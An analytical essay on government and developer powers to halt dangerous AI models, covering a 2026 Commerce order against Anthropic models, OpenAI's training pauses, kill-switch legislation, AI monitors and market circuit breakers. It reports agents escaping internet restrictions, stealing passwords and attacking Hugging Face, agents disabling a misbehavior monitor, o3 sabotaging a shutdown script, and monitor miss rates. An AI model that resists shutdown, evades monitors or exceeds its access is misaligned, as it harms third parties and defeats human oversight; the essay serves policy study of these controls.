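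Chip makers can only refuse to sell more chips. Nvidia, the largest, said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers would look for them. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license. If each license lasted 30 days and the renewal dates were spread evenly, a refusal to renew would switch off half the chips by day 15 and the rest by day 30. One-day licenses would allow a much faster shutdown, but then a breakdown at the licensing office could stop every chip in the country within a day.

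### The order of June 12

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a deployment within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. Mythos 5, available only to selected organizations, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported the shutdown the same day.

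Commerce had not asked for a general shutdown, but to obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind every request. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, explains that many requests come from other companies' software. An Ohio company's sales tool might pass on a question from an employee in Poland. Older Anthropic models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so customers could switch to them if their software allowed it.

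This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm. The controls were poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, Americans could have kept using a model their government considered unsafe, and an American criminal could have exploited the flaw as easily as a foreign one.

On June 26 the government let some "trusted" US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, CNA reported. Lifting the stop took 18 days, compared with hours to impose it.

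### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's case rests mostly on officials' statements outside the order. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model the government knew to be jailbroken. By his account, the order was a prompt response to a company that would not act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent the following two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never publicly explained the controls.

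Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

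Anthropic had a lot to lose because it was preparing to go public and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. It also admitted that no developer can fully prevent jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a broad one eventually. The government had been in dispute with the company since at least March over military uses of Claude.

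Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because Commerce published neither the evidence nor what changed by June 30. The department could have lifted the order because a real flaw had been fixed or because it had discovered a false alarm. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 would be the easiest to test, since anyone with the code and the request could try them on both models.

Slow correction matters even to someone who trusts the government's motives. In the earlier made-up example, a one-day pause that cost $1 million was worth ordering if the chance of a $1 billion disaster was above 0.1%. If the pause lasts 18 days at the same daily cost, the chance has to be above 1.8%. Officials who expect to take weeks to review an order therefore need much better evidence to issue one.

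The two sides disagreed less about the power than about how Commerce used it. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. After OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted users at the government's request, Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

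### OpenAI stops its own training

Commerce's order concerned a finished product, while OpenAI's own pauses, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, also covered training. On August 7, Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The paused training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and can teach agents to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

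The September pause was quicker and wider. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions, and the company stopped the run. Press Trust of India reported that by September 25 OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By September 28, the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

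OpenAI could single out the risky kinds of training, whereas Commerce had only one crude tool. Nobody had to prove a legal violation, and there was no order that anyone could appeal. The company also bore at least some of the losses from a false alarm.

But OpenAI decided alone when each pause should end. After the September incident, it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it named no outside party that had to agree. The pauses also came late. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were the attackers. Its first pause on Astra work was reported 18 days later, and it announced the training pause 29 days after July 20. Competitors were free to continue in the meantime.

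### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would give the government a power designed for AI. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a risky account and shut the whole system down. It also lists milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

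An emergency under the bill would go as follows.

1. The developer reports a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The government may act sooner if it finds out some other way.
2. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
3. The secretary orders a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
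4. The developer carries it out as soon as practicable, keeps the model's weights and activity records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied. Officials then check.
5. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

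Under these deadlines, Anthropic would have had an answer by June 19, eleven days before Commerce lifted its controls. But the answer could have been no, and an official who ignored the request would have kept the models offline.

The bill would probably not have covered the June case. It applies only after an incident has happened, and it defines an incident by the system's own behavior, such as resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that had harmed nobody would not obviously qualify.

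The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified either, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, while one of the models in the attack was unreleased. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its writers could not have had that case in mind.

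New models may also be exempt. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, but only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill exempts a model in the year of its release, when its dangers are least understood. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days.

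The bill caps the fine for defying an emergency order at $20 million a day. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would take longer.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that Lieu hopes to pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, and that Brett Guthrie, a Republican who also supports a kill switch, told a conference in October that something might pass in the last weeks before then. If the bill became law on January 3, Homeland Security would have until April 3 to write the rules on what developers must be able to switch off.

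In the Senate, John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on September 16 to fast-track a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch and leave the company in charge of it. Rand Paul's objection alone was enough to block the request. He thought an open-ended rule might reach ordinary software such as a doctor's prescription checker, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His worry about vague definitions was reasonable, but Kennedy rejected his counteroffer of a study committee as another delay.

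Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore stop a training run before anything had gone wrong, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly allow.

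### California's proposal

California also has a kill switch proposal, which Governor Gavin Newsom has moved toward slowly. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not require the ability to shut down a model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. After the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived the kill switch idea, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, September 18, 2026).

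The resulting report, published on November 16, recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and cancel the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown.

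The state would step in only if a developer could not or would not contain the danger itself. That makes a mistaken order less likely, but it could delay the state's response if the company kept promising a fix. The report therefore also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own.

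The proposal would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and would allow the state to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

California has no power today to stop a frontier training run or deployment. Its nearest precedent involves robotaxis. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, with immediate effect. It could do so because Cruise needed a permit to operate, which AI developers do not.

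Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and said on November 23 that he wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators could not introduce bills until December 7. In a regular session, the state's constitution makes each house wait 30 days before acting on a new bill unless three quarters of its members vote to skip the wait. Without that vote, the legislature could not act on a bill introduced on December 7 until after Newsom leaves office on January 4. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority," so the change of governor may delay the law but not prevent it.

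Congress could still block it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers, though one of its sponsors has proposed letting stricter state laws stand. If both the federal and state governments could order a stop, either could act when the other hesitated, but companies could also receive mistaken orders from either one.

### Europe's power to recall a model

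Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It can demand documents, test the model and open a "structured dialogue" in which the company may offer binding commitments. If a company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act sets no overall deadline for this process, and there is no known case of a recall.

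The law's main gap is that it exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, so the Commission would have trouble stopping a training run or a company's private use of a new model.

European privacy regulators have moved faster under a different law. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI on March 30, 2023, to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day. OpenAI restored access on April 28 after making changes. In January 2025, two days after asking the Chinese developer DeepSeek for information, the same regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy could still download and run them.

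Courts face a similar limit, since a judge can block a service quickly only when someone has brought a case and the people who control the connection to it are within the court's reach. On August 30, 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had failed to name a legal representative in the country. Most users lost access within a day, although some got around the block by routing their traffic through other countries. The court lifted the block on October 8.

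### What an emergency shutdown requires

Engineers have to carry out the order, whoever gives it, and they can't do so without preparation, starting with a list of every place where the model is running. OpenAI found another version of the shut-down models ten days after it began stopping its tests, even though it owned all the systems involved. If several cloud companies host a model, stopping it everywhere takes as long as the slowest company needs.

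The engineers then have to stop everything the model has started. An agent may have launched other programs or saved passwords, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and stolen passwords still work after the agent has stopped. The California report proposes protocols, agreed with cloud companies, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would test them regularly, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, partly to make sure that models can't resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers.

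The worry about resistance has some experimental support. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and the model is now old, but the results are a good reason to put the switch on a system the model can't edit.

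Customers need a backup in case their model is shut down. If a hospital's software depends on a single model, an official may hesitate to switch it off, and a mistaken order will do more damage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, who fears that a switch used too readily could itself cause economic harm. An older model on standby reduces that risk, as Opus 4.8 did for some of Anthropic's customers in June. Engineers should also save the weights and records before a shutdown, or investigators may never learn what went wrong.

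Stopping every developer at once is much harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need for a coordinated halt, such as the ability to locate AI chips, monitor what they compute and keep dangerous weights from spreading. Most of this takes years to build, so a government that waited for an emergency would have only the tools it already had. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that a data center had stopped and was not using its chips for something else.

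Once copies of a dangerous model have spread widely, the remaining options are drastic. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one, and found serious problems with all three. A developer can avoid the need for such measures by stopping the model while it still runs on a few known machines.

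## Do AI decision tools help central authorities more than networks?

To stop a dangerous model while it still runs on a few known machines, someone has to detect the danger early, and software can now do much of that work. AI tools might also remove two handicaps of central authorities, which lack some of what local people know and can read only so many reports a day. If AI fixed both problems, Wuhan and Chernobyl would be poor guides to how a future central authority would perform.

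### The case for the center

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents the case that AI helps central authorities more than networks, in answer to Hayek's argument that no planning board could gather the facts scattered among many people. AI can turn know-how that people could never write down into data by learning from records of skilled people at work. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find that out from its sales data. AI also lets one office take in far more information, since by 2025 a model could read hundreds of pages at once.

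Their model draws on the economic theory of who should own a firm's property. The model includes a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain.

1. The three agree on who will own each café's ovens.
2. Each makes an effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat.
3. They divide the profit. Each person's share depends on what he or she adds to every group that could form, including what each could earn alone.

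A manager who owns her ovens could still run the café if she fell out with headquarters. That fallback raises her share of the profit, so she has more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes. If headquarters owns all the ovens, she loses the fallback, but headquarters can run the two cafés together, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

Which effect is larger depends on two numbers. λ is the factor by which the return on a manager's effort is multiplied when headquarters directs both cafés, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that she could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is more efficient whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If she could realize a fifth of the value alone, joint direction has to raise the return on her effort by more than 60%.

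Suppose the ovens are useless without the manager's knowledge and she cannot hand it over. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the ovens, while she loses her fallback, so local ownership is always better, as Hayek concluded. If AI turns her knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and the earlier condition applies again.

The model treats limited attention similarly. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can track only *K* of them, central ownership is more efficient when λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 50 cafés and α still at a fifth, λ has to be above 6 if headquarters can track ten cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can track all 50.

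Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of this has already happened in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of US sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

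Most of this happened before modern AI, and mergers also made retailing more concentrated. Baking cookies is also a routine task that headquarters had years of data on, whereas there would be almost no data on a new kind of AI danger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that models do badly in rare situations, and they list other reasons to keep decisions local. Laws may forbid pooling data or require a human to decide. Signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Local decisions may also be better in periods of turbulence, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. An emergency is such a period, and the evidence on plant managers in the Great Recession fits this exception.

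The model is also a limited guide to response time, because it covers how much effort people make in advance and doesn't include time. Its two managers can't form a partnership without headquarters, so the model can show that a center would do better than isolated managers, but not that it would do better than a network.

### The case for everyone else

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI can spread headquarters' know-how outward as easily as it can bring local knowledge to headquarters. A restaurant owner, for example, could use AI to forecast demand and manage stock, which once took a head office. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Hugging Face's investigators similarly benefited from using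 an open-weight model to analyze the July attack.

AI also reduces the work of keeping many organizations in touch. If 20 organizations each follow the other 19, they have 380 streams of messages to read, while a central office that follows all 20 has only 20. At an hour per stream, including any translation, the network would spend 380 hours reading and the central office 20. If AI cut the hour to a minute, the network would spend a little over six hours, shared among 20 organizations, and the central office 20 minutes. The central office would still do less work, but saving six hours is a weak reason to create one.

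Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to the tools, and he warns that wide access also equips attackers. Developers share this worry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company would at first limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Defenders outside that group had to work with weaker tools.

Research on earlier office technology suggests that its effect on power depends on what the tool does. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) covers about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Plant managers and workers made more of the decisions where they had better software for finding information and planning, while the people above them decided more where firms had better internal networks for passing messages.

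A worker with a problem can work out the answer or ask her boss. If working it out takes three hours and asking takes one, she asks. If a tool lets her work it out in half an hour, she makes the decision herself. If a tool instead lets her ask in five minutes, she also sends up easier problems that she used to solve herself.

AI can serve as an information tool or a communication tool. A hospital technician uses it as an information tool when asking a chatbot whether a strange log entry means an attack. A regulator uses it as a communication tool when software condenses a thousand incident reports into one page. An agent that shuts down a program by itself fits neither description, because it acts on the spot but follows rules that someone else wrote. It gives the rule-writer more power and can still respond without first contacting headquarters.

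If all 20 organizations in the network ask the same AI model, they will tend to share its mistakes, and their separate judgments will be less useful. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a slower danger. In the paper's model, accurate AI advice can lead people to put less effort into learning, and if the advice is accurate enough, their shared general knowledge may eventually vanish. A central staff could lose its expertise in the same way, but the loss could hurt the network more because independent judgment is its main advantage.

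### An AI mediator for groups that disagree

Pluralist checks are slowest when several actors must agree, so a tool that speeds up agreement would help them a great deal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind, called the Habermas Machine, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

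Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked the winner of this simulated election. The participants ranked several such winners and wrote criticisms of their favorite, and the system produced revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

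Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as mediator, with training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals.

More importantly, people moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. Minorities had a weight of 36% in the revised statements, more than their average 29% share of the groups.

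A demographically representative sample of 200 people then used the machine in three weekly sessions. Their views shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions, though the evidence for some of those shifts was weak. Their views on Brexit did not change.

The AI mediator wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But people still have to read, think and write. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that their attention is the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. A representative could argue for a company all night, but the company's board would still want to read the deal before stopping a training run. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that Americans took 20 years to settle on a new system for allocating donated kidneys. Software could have summarized the public comments much sooner, but patients and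 doctors would still have had to accept the trade-offs.

Agreement was also easier to reach in the experiment than it would be between rival developers. The participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas the first company to pause may lose its lead. The machine can find wording that everyone accepts, but it can't remove that risk. It doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues tested it only on small groups.

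Critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion steered toward consensus. This matters in an emergency, because the person who disagrees may be the only one who has noticed the danger, and a well-worded compromise could obscure the warning. The public may also resist the use of AI in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the British results with a less favorable survey of 1,850 Germans, although the Germans were judging the idea and not the AI's actual output.

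### When officials are afraid to report

Even with excellent software, a central authority depends on the data people give it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could therefore make autocrats' decisions worse. Officials and citizens who fear punishment produce misleading data, and a model trained on that data learns its distortions. The leader acts on the results and receives more misleading data, with no free press or competitive elections to expose the error. They see a different danger in democracies, where algorithms may deepen polarization.

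Their argument fits the early weeks of Covid, when local officials in Wuhan kept cases out of China's online reporting system. An AI monitoring that system for outbreaks could not have analyzed cases that nobody had entered.

Automatic monitoring can solve part of the problem by replacing people who are afraid to report bad news. When China automated its air-pollution monitoring, reported levels of particle pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that the earlier figures were too low (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*). Like these monitors, an AI agent's activity logs record what the agent did whether or not anyone wants to tell the government. An authority that could read those logs directly would avoid some of the delays that fear causes. It would still need employees to report things that no log contains,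 such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning.

The evidence that AI helps autocrats control people is stronger. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also developed more new software, including commercial products.

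But control can deprive a government of information. The protests of November 2022 were one of the few public signs of how unpopular zero-Covid had become. A state that could prevent such protests might carry out its orders more smoothly but take longer to discover its mistakes.

### The developers' own monitors

AI developers have been the fastest to use AI to watch for danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its agents, outlined in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors scan a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI reviewers, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. The system pages staff about probable serious security breaches, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless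 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the new rule, doubt leads to a pause, which is close to a pre-set trigger. This reverses what happened on June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue.

The rule also changes what happens when there are more alerts than staff can investigate. Suppose the system pages staff 100 times a day and each alert takes the full 30 minutes to investigate. That is 50 hours of work a day, slightly more than two people could do working around the clock. If only one person is on duty, about half of the flagged activities should be paused, whereas under the old arrangement they might have continued unexamined. The danger is that staff tired of needless pauses will start dismissing alarms too easily.

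According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the attack looked like.

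The September 20 escape was a better test. Business Today reports that the system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If the run still continued for two hours, as California alleges, and the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about an hour and a half. If so, detection was faster, but staff were slow to decide how to respond.

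Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Monitors can also be targets, as Rao (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.

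Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. For customers who use Astra, monitors can already stop an agent without waiting for a person, and OpenAI warns that they will sometimes halt legitimate work. A wrongly stopped task is usually easy to restart, so frequent false alarms are tolerable here. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside training models to behave as intended, confining them to isolated environments and blocking dangerous actions.

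### If governments lack such tools

Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity being monitored. At that rate, the entire $10 million annual budget of CAISSI, the US government's testing center, would pay to monitor about $50 million worth of computing, leaving nothing for staff.

The center has problems besides funding. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more funding, while critics fear officials could change or suppress its findings. The center has also stopped publishing its research, so other governments, auditors and journalists learn less from it.

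If a government lacks its own AI tools, developers keep most of the advantage, because the press, courts and state attorneys general lack them too. Officials then have to ask a company what its agents did and accept much of the answer. Rival developers gain little because they can't see each other's alerts. Foreign governments that invest in monitoring could know more about a dangerous model than the government of the country where it runs.

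The government could get a monitor faster by buying one from a developer than by building its own, but it might then share the developer's blind spots. Britain's AI Security Institute avoids some of this by running its own tests. It would be cheaper for a developer's system to page an outside inspector whenever it pages the developer's staff. The inspector would still miss whatever the detectors missed, but would learn of any alarm within minutes and could see whether the staff paused the activity within 30 minutes.

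## What changes if AI progress becomes much faster?

The length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every few months, and at that pace half an hour is a short time to check an alarm. If progress became much faster, delays that now seem harmless could determine whether anyone can still contain a dangerous model.

### What a delay costs

If AI capability doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a response that takes *T* days. METR's latest measurements put the doubling time at about 110 days.

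| Doubling time | Growth during a 5-day response | 20-day response | 90-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.03 times | 1.12 times | 1.7 times |
| 30 days | 1.12 times | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 10 days | 1.4 times | 4 times | 512 times |
| 1 day | 32 times | About a million times | No meaningful figure |

In September, OpenAI took about five days to go from one escaped agent to a broad pause. The first version of President Trump's order on frontier models had a 90-day review period.

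*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that years of advances could fit into months or less. With a doubling time of 120 days, three years of progress is about nine doublings. If those nine took three months, capability would double every ten days, a rate nobody has observed.

Suppose a model becomes impossible to contain once its capability reaches four times the level at which someone first noticed trouble. With a 120-day doubling time, that takes 240 days, so the 90-day response is in time. With a ten-day doubling time, it takes 20 days, so the five-day response succeeds and the 90-day response fails. If capability doubles every day, it takes two days and both responses fail. Replacing a 90-day institution with a five-day one therefore changes the outcome only if the doubling time is between 2.5 and 45 days. The fourfold margin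 is invented, and a smaller one would make delay matter at slower speeds too. With any margin, though, sufficiently fast progress would make every new human decision too late, even one made by a single official.

The formula leaves out several factors. Most gains arrive with new models, so capability rises in jumps. If a developer finishes a model every 60 days, a 20-day delay has a one-in-three chance of including a new one and otherwise matters little. Training also needs chips, electricity and time, and a shortage of any of these might end a ten-day doubling time long before three months had passed. Skills also improve unevenly, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to capability. A model might become more dangerous by learning to copy itself to outside computers than by several doublings in the length of the programming tasks it can complete.

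The largest numbers in the table mean very little. If a model can finish a 40-hour task now, a 512-fold gain would let it finish a task that would take one person about ten years, which we can still imagine. A millionfold gain would extend that to about 21,000 years, and nobody knows what such a task would look like.

### Five seconds in the futures market

A pre-set trigger may still work when a new decision would come too late. Stock exchanges have used such triggers, called circuit breakers, for decades.

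On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a contract on the future value of the S&P 500, because the next trades might have set off a cascade of automatic sales. No official could have made that decision in time. The pause lasted five seconds, and the price then rebounded, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two agencies that oversee futures and shares. The agencies' final report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause.

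Trading in individual shares went worse, and some fell to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, which may have pushed orders to other exchanges with even fewer buyers, though some people thought the slowdown helped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades after the close. An AI developer has no comparable way to take back passwords that its agent has stolen.

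The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Exchanges had raised the threshold to 10% after October 1997, when lower triggers closed the market early over a fall of about 7%. The stock exchange IEX (2020) recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better in 2010. Under rules that regulators approved in 2012, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading everywhere for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

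The market-wide circuit breaker's 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, once just one second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges that run the system wrote that report, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found a stabilizing effect overall, despite bigger price swings just after trading reopened. According to MIT Sloan, finance professor Hui Chen was less sure that so many pauses were necessary during a real economic shock.

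A known threshold can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that prices swing more as the market approaches a trigger, which makes a halt more likely. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after four trading days, two of which the halts had cut short. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that they failed to stabilize the market. A developer that expects a halt at a published capability level might similarly hurry its other training runs. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that basing the trigger on volatility instead of the size of the price fall would reduce the effect in markets.

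### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no such trigger on the system that failed. On August 1, 2012, it lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a small mistake: a technician copied new software to only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders even after they had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's computers had emailed staff 97 error messages before the market opened, but staff did not usually read messages of that type. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused the same fault there.

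The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Knight ended with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady pace, the account passed its limit within a second.

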